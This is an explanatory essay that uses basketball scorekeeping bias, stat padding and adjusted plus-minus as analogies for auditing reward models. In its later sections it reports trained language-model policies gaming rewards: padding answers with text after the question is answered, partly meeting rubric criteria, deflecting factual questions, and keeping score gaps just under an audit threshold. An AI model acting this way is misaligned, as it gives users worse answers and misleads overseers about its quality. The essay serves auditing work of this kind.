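Scorekeepers did not credit an assist on 34.4% of passes, so a model that always predicts an assist is wrong 34.4% of the time. A model that used only who was playing and who was keeping score did no better. Adding the context of each pass removed about four-fifths of the errors, so scorekeepers mostly respond to what happens on the court. With context included, the scorekeeper terms lowered the error rate by only another 0.4 percentage points, or about 330 passes in the season.

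Scorekeepers matter even if accounting for them barely changes the misclassification rate. That rate changes only when a scorekeeper term moves a prediction across the 50% line, but a slightly higher chance of credit on every pass adds up. On average, Utah's scorekeeper credited the home team with 3.4 fewer assists a game than an average scorekeeper would have, and New Orleans's credited the home team with 2.3 more. Teams averaged 22 assists a game, so the difference between the two arenas was about a quarter of a typical total. An auditor who judged a reward model's bias only by how often it changed the winner of a pair could overlook a similar effect on mean reward.

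Scorekeeper effects also persisted from season to season. When van Bommel and Bornn fitted the model to three seasons separately, the generosity estimates for each pair of seasons correlated at 0.78 to 0.89. The bias estimates correlated at 0.46 to 0.63, probably because only the home team's passes provide evidence about bias. The team terms correlated little or not at all from one season to the next, which is plausible because players and coaches move more often than scorekeepers do.

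The model could then estimate how many assists each player would have had with an average scorekeeper and no other special treatment. Gordon Hayward of Utah went from 287 assists to about 315, mostly because of the adjustment for his home scorekeeper. Chris Paul of the Los Angeles Clippers lost 35 of his 729 but remained fourth in the league. The home scorekeeper accounted for only 11 of those 35. Another 16 came from a term for Paul himself, because scorekeepers credited his passes more often than the context predicted.

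That term is hard to interpret. Scorekeepers may favour famous passers, as Rucker's story about Stockton suggests, or Paul's passes may have been better in a way the cameras did not measure. The adjusted totals remove the whole term, so they penalise Paul for any real skill it contains. Positions showed a similar pattern, with a point guard's chance of an assist on an otherwise average pass nearly eight percentage points higher than a centre's. An auditor who finds that a judge consistently prefers one model's answers faces the same ambiguity, and holding a few measured features constant will not fully resolve it.

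### When a home advantage is the scorekeeper's doing

Scorekeepers have more influence over statistics that require judgement. *Home Sweet Home* (Van Bommel, Bornn and colleagues, 2019) compared home and away teams across 141,640 American college games. Home teams had 15.1% more assists and 18.8% more blocks, the two most subjective statistics. For the other statistics, the home advantage ranged from 0.9% to 7.9%. Some of the advantage in assists is real, since home teams also shoot better and an assist requires a made basket. But better play is unlikely to explain why the home advantage is so much larger for assists and blocks than for the other statistics.

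College teams also play some games on neutral courts, which helps to show where the advantage comes from. Of the 15.1% home advantage in assists, 11.3 points separated home teams from teams on neutral courts, and 3.8 points separated those teams from visitors. Van Bommel and colleagues take this as a sign that scorekeepers favour the home team more than they penalise visitors.

The bias is also greatest on close calls. The Ringer's *The NBA’s Home-Court Assist Advantage Is No More* describes a 2015 analysis by Seth Partnow, who sorted baskets by the time between the catch and the shot. When the shot came within half a second, home and visiting passers got assists equally often. When it came after a second or more, scorekeepers were more likely to credit the home passer.

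Rebounds leave less room for judgement, but scorekeepers may still be generous when a player is near a round number. In *Statistical Anomalies Associated with NBA Scorekeepers*, Diemer, Kim and Kneavel set out to test Rucker's claims across the league. According to Temple University's *Are NBA scorekeepers stuffing the box scores?*, they took each team's top two rebounders in every season from 2000 to 2018 and found that home scorekeepers pushed players close to ten rebounds into double figures. Chicago, Cleveland, Denver, Miami and the Clippers had the largest differences between home and road. The sample of 72,399 games must count each game once per player, since the league plays only 1,230 a season. The result is suggestive, but a player with nine rebounds may also try harder for the tenth, especially at home, and totals alone cannot separate his effort from the scorekeeper's help.

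Two accusations against NBA scorekeepers show that the size of a home advantage is weak evidence of its cause. In January 2023 a Reddit user accused the Memphis scorekeeper of inflating the statistics of Jaren Jackson Jr., who was averaging 4.1 blocks at home and 2.2 on the road, according to Bleacher Report, or 86% more at home. CBS Sports' *Grizzlies, Jaren Jackson Jr. stat controversy, explained* recounts that the reporter Kevin O'Connor then watched all 66 of Jackson's home blocks in slow motion and found three mistakes.

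Michael Jordan had nearly the same gap in 1987–88, when he was Defensive Player of the Year. Sports Illustrated's *Data Reveals Bulls Might Have Padded Michael Jordan's Stats During DPOY Season* gives his combined steals and blocks as 5.5 per 36 minutes at home and 3.02 on the road, a difference of 82%. In Jordan's case, though, the film supported the accusation. According to Next Impulse Sports, Yahoo Sports reviewed six games in which scorekeepers had credited him with 28 steals and could find only 12. Six games are a small part of a season, but these errors are far larger than any O'Connor found in Memphis.

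### Whether the home assist gap has closed

The Ringer reports that, for decades, the share of baskets with an assist was 5% to 8% higher for home teams. The gap narrowed to 3% or 4% for most of the 2010s and then to about 2% in the three seasons up to 2019–20. In 2017–18, the NBA added an auditor at its replay centre who reviews plays during breaks and can recommend corrections to the scoring crew in the arena. Scorers in different arenas also became more alike in how freely they credited assists. The auditor probably contributed to both changes, although the gap had already begun to shrink.

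The home-away gap in assists has stayed small. StatMuse totals for 2025–26 give 21 teams 0.633 assists per made basket at home and 0.625 away. The home figure is only 1.3% higher, and better passing could explain some of that. The gap in blocks has varied more. It almost vanished after the auditor's arrival, then rose sharply in 2019–20. In 2025–26 the same 21 teams blocked about 5% more shots per game at home than away, though this comparison doesn't account for visitors missing more shots.

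Scorekeepers can become less biased without becoming more accurate, because they can be too generous to both teams. Four writers at Defector reviewed all 317 assists from one night in March 2024 and rejected 20% of them. They rejected 24% of the road teams' assists and 16% of the home teams', the opposite of the traditional bias. Rucker, by contrast, thinks that more than 95% of assists are now accurate. The 20% is a rough figure, because it covers only one night's games and the writers disagreed among themselves. One marked six plays for further review, and another judged all six to be assists.

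### Giving every scorer the same answers

An auditor can compare reward models more cleanly than analysts can compare scoring crews in basketball. Only one crew keeps the official statistics of an NBA game, so analysts have to estimate what another crew would have recorded. Several reward models can score the same answers, as can judges, which are language models instructed to grade answers. Differences in their scores then can't come from differences in the answers.

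For each scorer and policy, the auditor averages the scores over one fixed set of prompts. The average has four parts:

mean score = policy's quality + scorer's generosity + scorer's bias towards that policy + noise

Subtracting A's mean score from B's removes the generosity, since it is the same for both. Comparing this gain between two scorers removes the policy's quality as well:

scorer-specific gain = (B − A on scorer 1) − (B − A on scorer 2)

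The remainder is the difference between the two scorers' biases towards B, plus noise. The auditor can estimate the noise by resampling the prompts, as in the test for discrimination. It will be larger than the noise in a single gain because the calculation uses four averages instead of two.

The scorers must use the same scale for this to work. One reward model may spread its scores twice as widely as another even if both rank every answer the same way. To correct for that, the auditor can multiply each reward model's score differences by a constant c, chosen so that the Bradley–Terry formula best fits a set of human comparisons. If c is 0.5, a reward difference of 1.6 corresponds to log-odds of 0.8. The answers in this set should come from policies other than A and B. If the auditor fitted c to comparisons between A and B, the multiplier would shrink each reward model's prediction to match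 the raters' choices and hide the discrepancy under investigation.

A policy trained against a reward model is like the home team, so the comparison should include policies that were not trained against it. An auditor could score the starting model, A, B, and a policy trained from the same starting point with a different reward model. If the original reward model's extra credit grows from the starting model to A and from A to B, but the other policy gets none, training has probably moved the answers towards the original reward model's weaknesses. If the other policy also gets the extra credit, the original reward model more likely has a general preference for a style that training tends to produce.

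With only two scorers, the auditor can't tell whether one overrates B or the other underrates it. A third scorer with no connection to either policy or to the other scorers can help, much as neutral courts did in the college study. It should come from a different model family than the policies, because a scorer gives a small home advantage to policies that share its ancestry. In 2026, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that this bonus was about 0.1 standard deviations. If one standard deviation were worth 1.0 in log-odds, the bonus would be 0.1, which is more than the entire advantage that the raters gave to B.

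Scorers can also favour a policy for its style, even when they have no family connection to it, as Chatbot Arena voters did with Llama 4. To look for such effects, the auditor can calculate B's gain separately for prompts with a checkable answer and prompts that call for judgement, as Partnow's result suggests. If the scorers agree about B on the checkable prompts and disagree on the rest, bias is a likely explanation. A gain that is large only on the judgement prompts is weaker evidence, since B may have improved more on those.

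When a scorer-specific gain appears, someone should read the answers, as O'Connor watched the blocks. Sorting the prompts by how much B's gain differs between the two scorers puts the most informative pairs first. A reader who can't see the scores can then judge whether B's answer is any better.

### Errors that an ensemble shares

Developers sometimes combine several reward models into an ensemble and train against the average score, hoping that the members' errors cancel. How well this works depends on how similar the errors are. If each of k reward models has errors with variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

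σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

A few dissimilar reward models reduce the error variance more than many similar ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce it to 60% of its original value, and fifty reduce it only to 51%. With a correlation of 0.1, five models would reduce it to 28%.

In *PoEM*, other models in the same family could account for much of the variation in a reward model's scores, so reward models from the same family are likely to be similar. An ensemble of them therefore provides far less independent evidence than you would expect from its size.

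The formula covers errors that vary in sign. A constant bias is worse because averaging does not reduce it. If every member of the ensemble adds 0.2 for a confident tone, the average is also 0.2 too high. A more cautious ensemble uses the lowest score any member gives an answer. This limits the damage when a single member is badly wrong, but the lowest score still includes the extra 0.2. Comparing the members' scores won't reveal the bias either, because it raises them all equally.

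### A second opinion on checkpoint B

In the invented audit, the developer obtains a second reward model and puts it on the same scale as the original. It scores the same answers, with these results:

| Source | A | B | B's lead in log-odds | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 69% predicted |
| Second reward model | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 57% predicted |
| Human raters | – | – | 0.08 | 52% observed |

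The second reward model scores A 0.6 lower than the original does. This offset doesn't affect preferences, which depend only on differences between rewards, such as B's lead over A. Of B's 0.8 lead on the original reward model, 0.5 is specific to that model.

A gain that appears under only one scorer may still be real, because the second reward model might have failed to detect it. In this case, though, the raters' choices rule out a lead close to 0.8.

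The remaining 0.3 is also too high. The raters' central estimate of B's lead was 0.08 in log-odds, and the top of their margin of error was about 0.20, a win rate of 55.1%. Both reward models therefore seem to share an overestimate of about 0.22. They may overrate the same features, or both may be overconfident about answers like B's. An ensemble would not have solved this, because the average of the two leads is 0.55, which predicts that B wins 63% of comparisons, and even the smaller lead predicts 57%.

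The developer could continue training with the second reward model instead of the original. That would stop rewarding whatever earned the scorer-specific 0.5, but the excess that both models share would remain. The second model's lower figure for B also comes from a policy that has never trained against it. Once that training begins, the policy can start to exploit the second model's weaknesses, so the developer will need another outside scorer to check the result.

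## Looking for behaviour shaped by the scoring rule

Both reward models in the invented audit overestimate how often people will prefer checkpoint B, so comparing their scores doesn't show what B does to earn the excess. The auditor can instead look for signs in B's behaviour that training has fitted it to the scoring rule. These signs are easiest to find when the rule has a cut-off. A tenth rebound helps a team about as much as a ninth, but only the tenth can complete a triple-double. If players finish with exactly ten rebounds more often than the neighbouring totals would suggest, some of them were probably aiming for ten. Economists call this bunching, and have found it in taxpayers' incomes at points where the tax rate changes.

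### Counting both sides of a cut-off

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) introduced a widely used test for a pile-up at a cut-off. In McCrary's example, a doctor plans to give a heart drug to everyone in waiting room A and a placebo to everyone in waiting room B. If the patients find out, room A will be crowded. The test measures how much more crowded one side of a cut-off is than the other.

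The analyst first sorts the observations into narrow bins, with an edge exactly at the cut-off so that no bin mixes the two sides. The next step is to fit one line to the heights of the bins below the cut-off and another to those above it, giving most weight to the nearest bins. A single smooth curve would average across any jump and hide it. Each line gives an estimate of how common values are right at the cut-off, f₋ from below and f₊ from above. The size of the jump is

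θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

For example, if the lines reach the cut-off at heights of 100 and 130, θ is 0.26, which corresponds to a 30% jump. Dividing θ by its standard error gives a t-ratio, which would rarely exceed about 2 if the true distribution were smooth.

McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote. He found no jump at 50% in elections to the US House of Representatives, where parties can't control their vote share precisely enough to turn a narrow loss into a narrow win. But he found strong evidence of a jump in votes on bills inside the House, where members can make deals and check that their colleagues keep them.

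The test can miss manipulation that goes in both directions. In another of McCrary's examples, teachers fail some students who had just passed an exam, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who had just failed. The two groups swap places, so the distribution doesn't change.

### Round numbers in the NBA

Lusher, He and Fick (2018), in *Are professional basketball players reference-dependent?*, applied the test to 718,536 player-games (one player's statistics from one game) from the 1986 to 2015 seasons. They tested every two-point step between 8 and 47 points. The jumps at 10, 20, 30 and 40 were statistically significant, and each had a higher t-ratio than the neighbouring steps. The effect is small in absolute terms. Players had 861 more games of 20 or 21 points than a smooth curve predicted, or about 29 a season across the league.

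Rebounds show a similar pattern when a player also has at least ten points and ten assists. In those games, ten rebounds is more common than nine, even though the most common total is four and ten should therefore be rarer. Ten is also nearly twice as common as eleven, but this is weaker evidence because high totals become rarer anyway. Home scorekeepers may have been generous in crediting some of the tenth rebounds, though they have much less discretion over points. A coach who rests a player after a triple-double would also reduce the number of elevens, even if the player never changed how he played.

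The bunching in points came mostly from games decided by 15 points or more, and was stronger for home players. In the second half of the season, it came mainly from players on teams that had lost at least a third of their games. Lusher and colleagues conclude that players chase personal targets once the team's result is settled, and that they care how their fans judge them. If so, much of this chasing happens when it can do little harm, as in Antetokounmpo's game against Washington.

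A bunching test finds only the attempts that succeed, and failed attempts may hurt the team more. After a game in January 2016, Draymond Green of Golden State blamed himself for nearly losing his team the game by going after a triple-double. He finished with nine assists, so his game doesn't add to the bunching at ten.

### Better free throws just below the target

If players were padding their points, you might expect them to shoot more often when they are just short of a round number. Lusher and colleagues looked at 2.3 million shots from the 2004 to 2015 seasons and found no such jump in attempts. What changed was how well players shot free throws:

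| Target | Success two points short | Success one point short | Success with target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 78.5% | 79.1% | 78.4% |
| 30 points | 79.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| 40 points | 83.1% | 86.2% | 80.9% |

The fall from 86.2% with 39 points to 80.9% with 40 is large but uncertain, because few players reach 40. Its standard error is 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 11. A more reliable estimate uses all 694,062 free throws and controls for the player, the game and the quarter. Players were 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more likely to make a free throw that would bring them to a round number. They also took their other shots about an inch closer to the basket, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

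Making an extra free throw gives the team a point even if the player concentrated only to reach a target. Chasing a target can therefore produce real value, so bunching alone does not prove padding, only that the target influenced somebody. The analyst still has to find out whether the outcome improved. Basketball play-by-play data can answer this only in part, because they include only passes that become assists and so can't show whether a player with 38 points ignored an open teammate.

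### The case against Russell Westbrook

In April 2017 Russell Westbrook of Oklahoma City broke the record for triple-doubles in a season with his 42nd. Tymins, in *Is Westbrook Stat-Stuffing?*, used that season's play-by-play records to test whether Westbrook sped up as he approached ten rebounds or assists. For rebounds up to ten, the fitted equation was

minutes since last rebound = 6.31 + 0.87 × (rebounds still needed) − 0.23 × (minutes remaining)

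Tymins concluded that Westbrook got each rebound 52 seconds sooner than the one before, and each assist 62 seconds sooner.

But a ninth rebound occurs only in games where Westbrook was already rebounding fast. Suppose a player always plays 36 minutes, and gets a rebound every three minutes in half his games and every six minutes in the other half. He finishes the fast games with twelve rebounds and the slow ones with six. His average wait for each of the first six rebounds is four and a half minutes. From the seventh onwards only the fast games remain, so the average falls to three minutes, even though he never changes pace within a game.

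Controlling for the time remaining doesn't solve this. With ten minutes left, a player who needs one more rebound has been rebounding faster that night than a player who needs five. The coefficient of 0.87 therefore partly reflects differences in rebounding rate between games, when it should compare later rebounding with earlier rebounding in the same game.

Tymins then included rebounds beyond ten and added a variable for whether Westbrook had passed that total:

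minutes since last rebound = 13.99 − 0.76 × (rebounds so far) − 0.21 × (minutes remaining) + 1.02 × (over ten)

The equation adds the same 1.02 minutes to every wait beyond the threshold, so the wait lengthens only once, when Westbrook crosses it. Each later wait is still 0.76 minutes shorter than the one before. Tymins misread the equation by subtracting 0.76 from 1.02 and concluding that each rebound after ten came about 16 seconds slower than the previous one.

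The one-time slowdown is still the best evidence in the article, because the mix of fast and slow games should change gradually rather than suddenly at ten. The shift is 1.70 minutes for assists and significant at the 1% level, but for rebounds it is significant only at the 10% level. The regressions also do not control for time on the bench, so a coach who rested Westbrook after he reached ten could have produced the same shift.

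Westbrook also rebounded more slowly in blowouts. For each additional point of margin, in either direction, his wait for the next rebound was about six seconds longer, which adds up to two minutes at a 20-point margin. This is the opposite of the league-wide pattern, though rest might again explain it. The analysis doesn't establish whether Westbrook was chasing triple-doubles or examine how much his rebounds were worth to the team.

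A better test would use only possessions when Westbrook was on court and allow for a different rebounding rate in each game. The analyst would check whether his chance of getting the next rebound rose when he had eight or nine rebounds and dropped when he had ten. The analyst would then repeat the test at seven and at twelve, where he had no special incentive to rebound.

### Shots that players declined to take

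Players can also protect a statistic by avoiding useful shots such as the heave, a very long shot taken just before a quarter ends, when the opponents won't have time to respond. According to DNVR, a Denver sports site, players have made 239 of 6,413 shots from beyond half court since 2013–14, or 3.7%. At three points each, an attempt is worth about 0.11 points to the team and carries almost no risk for it. But a miss lowers the player's shooting percentage, and CBS Sports notes that some contracts pay bonuses based on that percentage.

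Many players therefore avoided heaves. Kevin Durant took nine in 17 seasons, according to Yardbarker (2025). Others shot just after the buzzer, so they seemed to try but the attempt didn't count. *In the Age of Curry and Smarter Stats* (Jones, 2018) reports that the guard Tim Frazier admitted in an interview to doing this a couple of times. Daryl Morey, then Houston's general manager, had told the forward Shane Battier that the team left heaves out of its own statistics. Battier kept releasing the ball late, and Morey explained that Battier's next team might not leave them out.

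The NBA changed how it records missed heaves for the 2025–26 season. AP's *NBA revises 'heave rule' stats for deep end-of-quarter shots* explains that the change covers shots from at least 36 feet in the last three seconds of the first three quarters, on plays that start in the backcourt. A miss now counts as an attempt by the team and not by the player, who still gets credit if the shot goes in. DNVR reports that players took 294 heaves through November 2025, up from 151 over the same period a year earlier, and made seven, up from three. A trial in the G League, the NBA's development league, had produced a 44% increase in heaves.

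These comparisons are between seasons, so other differences may have contributed. They are still better evidence of motive than clustering in the totals, because the league changed the incentive while the value of the shot stayed the same. An auditor can run a similar test by moving a cut-off in the reward, retraining from the same starting model and checking whether the behaviour moves with the cut-off.

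A search for surplus credit can miss avoidance, such as a player declining to attempt a heave, because the box score doesn't record shots that nobody takes. Language models can learn avoidance too. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues found that policies trained against one of their reward models learned to deflect factual questions instead of answering them.

### Where language-model rewards have cut-offs

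Bunching tests don't work on an ordinary reward model, because its score is smooth. Training favours every small increase in reward, so a padding policy's scores needn't bunch at 1.8 or any other value. A density test on checkpoint B's rewards could therefore find nothing even if the checkpoint's entire gain of 0.8 came from padding. The tests become useful when developers add a cut-off, such as a pass mark on a coding task, a length limit or a rule that sends suspicious answers for extra checks.

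Wang and colleagues tested a rule of the last kind. During training, they audited any answer whose score from the main reward model exceeded its score from a second reward model by more than a fixed threshold. An audited answer received the gold reward instead of the usual one, minus a penalty if the usual reward had been far too high. The policy could therefore gain by keeping the gap between the two scores just below the threshold.

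They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of gaps, leaving out a narrow window below the threshold, and compared the curve with the number of answers in the window. The window contained 3.7% more answers than the curve predicted. In a run with random audits, which had no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The difference was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 7.6, so the evidence is suggestive but weak. The share of answers audited rose from a planned 5% to 8.2%, so the policy did not escape the audits.

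Rubrics contain many small cut-offs. In rubric-based training, a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports 53,447 cases in which the training judge passed a criterion and three stronger judges all rejected it. In 36% of these cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, for example by listing fewer items than required.

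A policy is shaped by the cut-off at which the judge passes an answer, which may be lower than the one in the rubric. If a criterion asks for five warning signs but the judge accepts three, the auditor should look for an unusually large number of answers that give exactly three. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the share of criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects, which an auditor can use to find where the training judge is lenient.

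A policy can also pad a rubric score without bunching, by meeting many easy criteria instead of an important one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with an additive rubric. The model's score on the usual criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate doctor-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Because the total reward has no single cut-off, the auditor has to check which criteria the policy started meeting and which it stopped meeting.

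One remedy in the same paper creates stronger thresholds by sorting the criteria into groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In a group of four equally weighted criteria, meeting the first three earns nothing, and meeting the last earns the weight of all four. The method also denies credit for a group if the answer makes a specified serious error, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. This rule would probably produce a pile-up of exactly completed groups, which would be welcome if the answers really met the criteria.

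Developers sometimes put steps into a learned reward as well. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) gives similar answers the same reward so that a policy can't gain from tiny differences. On one prompt, this reduced the hedging that the original reward had encouraged. Capping the reward is simpler, but *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that a cap can make results worse by treating excellent answers the same as acceptable ones. An auditor looking for bunching near a cap needs the reward before capping, because capping itself makes scores pile up there.

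### Text after the question is answered

Text added after the model has answered the question may be the closest match to statistics collected in a blowout. It can't make a correct answer more correct, but it can still earn reward. Rubrics encourage it because they mostly list things to include. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% went to accuracy or to avoiding something.

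In one of their medical runs, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 and conciseness fell by 2.91. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an example of the same behaviour. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case.

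An auditor can mark the point where each answer resolves the question and compare how much text follows it at different checkpoints. On a maths problem, this is where the final result first appears. On a chat prompt, finding the point takes judgement, so the person marking it should not know which checkpoint produced the answer. If more text follows the point at later checkpoints, that is a reason to investigate. Some of that text may be a useful warning or a check of the result, so readers have to decide whether it helps.

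### Testing cut-offs that carry no reward

A jump at a cut-off may have nothing to do with the reward. Models tend to write lists of five or ten items, and software that stops every answer at a maximum length makes answers cluster at that length. The auditor should run a placebo check by repeating the test where no reward is at stake. Lusher and colleagues did this by testing every two-point step as well as the round numbers.

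Suppose a reward penalises answers of more than 500 words. The auditor measures the drop in the number of answers at 500 words and at 19 placebo lengths, including round numbers such as 400 and 600. If 500 were no different from the others, its drop would be the largest of the twenty only one time in twenty. The placebo lengths should not be right next to 500, because a real pile-up of answers at 500 would distort their results too.

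The starting model provides a second placebo. If its answers have the same drop at 500 words, training against the penalty didn't cause it. Training methods that set different limits for different prompts provide a third. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses one hard limit and gives a reward of −1 to any answer that exceeds it, but *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) varies the limit by prompt, with one at half the maximum length and another at a quarter. An auditor can look for a drop at the quarter mark on prompts whose limit is half. If the drop appears only on prompts whose limit is a quarter, the penalty is the likely cause.

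A density test can miss a real jump. Fitzgerald (2024) reran density tests with data from 36 published studies and found that, in over 44% of the tests, the data could not rule out an upward jump of 50%. When a test finds no significant jump, the auditor should therefore report the range of jump sizes consistent with the data.

That range depends on the number of answers near the cut-off. With N answers on each side, in windows of equal width, the standard error of θ is roughly √(2/N). With 400 on each side it is 0.07, so the test could easily miss a jump of 10%. Detecting a jump of 3.7% with 80% power would take about 12,000 on each side. An auditor can usually generate that many, since the test needs no human ratings, but people still have to judge whether the answers in the pile-up are any worse.

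## Estimating what each part contributes from changing lineups

An ordinary reward model has no cut-off for a density test to examine, so the auditor in the invented example still doesn't know which parts of checkpoint B's answers produced the extra 0.8. The obvious candidates are that B writes longer answers than A, ends more of them with a summary and gets more of them right. Because these changes came together, the average rewards alone can't show how much each one contributed.

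Basketball analysts have the same trouble isolating a player's contribution, because each player shares every result with four teammates. They use regression to estimate it from how results change as players are substituted. A typical NBA game has about 31 stretches of play between substitutions, called stints, and each lineup change provides a little evidence about the players who left and those who replaced them. Answers also contain different combinations of features, so an auditor can use the same kind of regression to estimate what each feature adds to the reward, and then repeat it with the raters' choices.

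### Adjusting plus-minus for the other players

Plus-minus is a team's scoring margin while a given player is on court. *Lecture 4*, from a course on sports analytics, calculates it for the 2024–25 season. Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, the Most Valuable Player, had +888, Nikola Jokic had +452 and LeBron James had −88. These totals also depend on everyone else on court, so James's figure doesn't show that he made his team worse.

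Rosenbaum (2004), in *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win*, took up a complaint he had often heard from basketball people, that "lots of players can fill up a stat sheet" without making a difference. Raw plus-minus ignores the stat sheet but flatters players with good teammates, so Rosenbaum's adjusted plus-minus estimates every player's effect at once:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

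Each observation is one stint, and y is the home team's margin per 100 possessions. Every player has an x, which is 1 if he is on court for the home team, −1 if he is on court for the visitors and 0 if he is not playing. The constant b₀ captures the home advantage. Least squares finds the values of b that minimize the squared errors. A player's b is his rating, the estimated change in his team's margin if he replaced a reference player while the other nine stayed the same. Rosenbaum gave extra weight to close finishes and little or none to play after the result was settled, when padding hurts a team least.

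An invented example shows what the adjustment does. A team has three players, P, Q and R, and plays two at a time against equally strong opponents, with each pair playing for the same length of time. P and Q win by 6, P and R win by 2, and Q and R draw. A player's raw plus-minus is the average margin of their two lineups, which is 4 for P, 3 for Q and 1 for R. R appears to help slightly, even though both of R's lineups did worse than the one without R.

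The adjusted ratings have to add up to the margins:

P + Q = 6

P + R = 2

Q + R = 0

Adding the three equations counts every player twice and gives 8, so the ratings total 4. Subtracting each pair's margin from 4 leaves the rating of the player who sat out. R's rating is therefore 4 − 6 = −2, Q's is 4 − 2 = 2 and P's is 4 − 0 = 4. R had a positive plus-minus only because of P and Q.

### Players who always appear together

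This works because every player spends some time apart from each of the others. If P and Q always play together and win by 6, ratings of 4 and 2 fit the result perfectly, but so do 6 and 0, or 10 and −4. The result determines only the sum of their ratings, and recording more games with the same lineup would make that sum more precise without helping to divide it between them.

Players who are rarely apart cause a milder version of the problem. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) describes a hypothetical ten-minute game in which a team of five plays three at a time. Player X always shares the court with player Y, but Y plays one minute without X, and the team loses that minute by 2. Least squares gives X a rating of 2 and Y a rating of 0. If the team had lost that minute by 1 instead, both ratings would be 1, so a single point in one minute determines whether X is rated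 above Y.

NBA coaches use fairly stable rotations, so many real ratings also depend on short spells. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, explains that least squares is still right on average in these conditions, but individual ratings vary too much to be reliable. Rosenbaum had two seasons of data and still found nine surprising names in his top 20. Six of the nine had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points per 100 possessions. With a standard error of 5, a 95% interval is almost 20 points wide, about the same as the 19.3-point gap between an average player and Kevin Garnett, who ranked first.

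### Shrinking the ratings

Sill (2010), in *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, argued that players who share the court are only part of the trouble. With hundreds of ratings to estimate from noisy margins, least squares also fits the noise. His remedy was ridge regression, which chooses the ratings that minimise

Σ nᵢ(yᵢ − predicted yᵢ)² + λ Σ bⱼ²

Here nᵢ is the number of possessions in stint i. The first sum is the usual squared error, and the second is a penalty on large ratings. A player's rating can be far from zero only if that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Analysts call the result regularised adjusted plus-minus, or RAPM.

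In the example with P, Q and R, the ridge ratings satisfy

(1 + λ)b + S = T

for each player, where S is the total of the three ratings and T is the sum of the margins in that player's lineups. T is 8 for P, 6 for Q and 2 for R. With λ = 1, adding the three equations gives 5S = 16, so S is 3.2 and P's rating is (8 − 3.2)/2 = 2.4.

| Player | Raw average | Adjusted | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
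| P | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Q | 3 | 2 | 1.4 |
| R | 1 | −2 | −0.6 |

The ridge ratings fit the three known results less well. They predict a margin of 3.8 for P and Q, who won by 6. The analyst accepts the worse fit because part of the 6 was probably luck.

Sill chose λ by repeatedly holding back some of the games and keeping the value that predicted them best. Interpreted as a prior belief, his preferred penalties amounted to assuming that players' true ratings have a standard deviation of about 3, so that 95% of players are between −6 and 6. Adding the penalty could greatly change an individual player's ranking. On one season of data, it moved Steve Blake from the 22nd percentile of the league to the 73rd.

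Ridge regression also produces individual ratings when the data cannot separate the players. If P and Q always play together and win by 6, a penalty of λ = 1 gives each of them a rating of 2. The equal split comes entirely from the penalty, which is smallest when a given total is shared equally. Terner and Franks warn that regularisation is "not a panacea" because the ratings of players who often share the court depend on the exact penalty. *STATS 50 Regularized Adjusted Plus Minus*, a set of Stanford course notes, adds that even the order of the players can change with λ. An analyst should therefore report λ with the ratings and check whether the conclusion holds for other reasonable values.

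### How well the ratings predict new games

Sill fitted his ratings to games up to February 2009 and used them to predict the margins in March and April, given which players were on court. The errors below are root mean square errors, which count large misses more heavily:

| Method | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Same home advantage in every game | 12.58 |
| Least squares, one season | 12.76 |
| Least squares, three seasons | 12.01 |
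| Ridge regression, one season | 11.54 |
| Ridge regression, three seasons | 11.47 |

With one season of data, least squares did worse than ignoring the players and predicting that every home team would win by 3.6 points. Ridge regression with one season of data beat least squares with three. But even the best version explained only 17% of the variation in margins.

A penalty doesn't guarantee good predictions, though. Omidiran (2013), in *Penalized Regression Models for the NBA*, fitted several models to the first 820 games of the 2010–11 season and predicted the other 410. Ridge regression missed the margin by an average of 16.0 points, compared with 10.5 for a dummy model that rated every player zero. Omidiran's own method used a different penalty and pulled each rating towards a value predicted from the player's box-score statistics. Its average error was about the same as the dummy model's,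 but it picked the wrong winner in 29% of games, compared with 39% for the dummy model.

Some analysts leave out players who rarely play because their ratings are noisy. Watts, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Dummy RAPM*, tested this on 16 seasons by dropping players who averaged less than ten minutes per appearance. Dropping them did not improve the predictions, but recording how many such players each team had on court cut the error from 12.897 to 12.856 points and improved 13 of the 16 seasons. The gain is tiny, but an auditor can use the same idea when there may be too few answers containing a footnote or a joke to estimate the value of each, by including a count of rare features in the regression.

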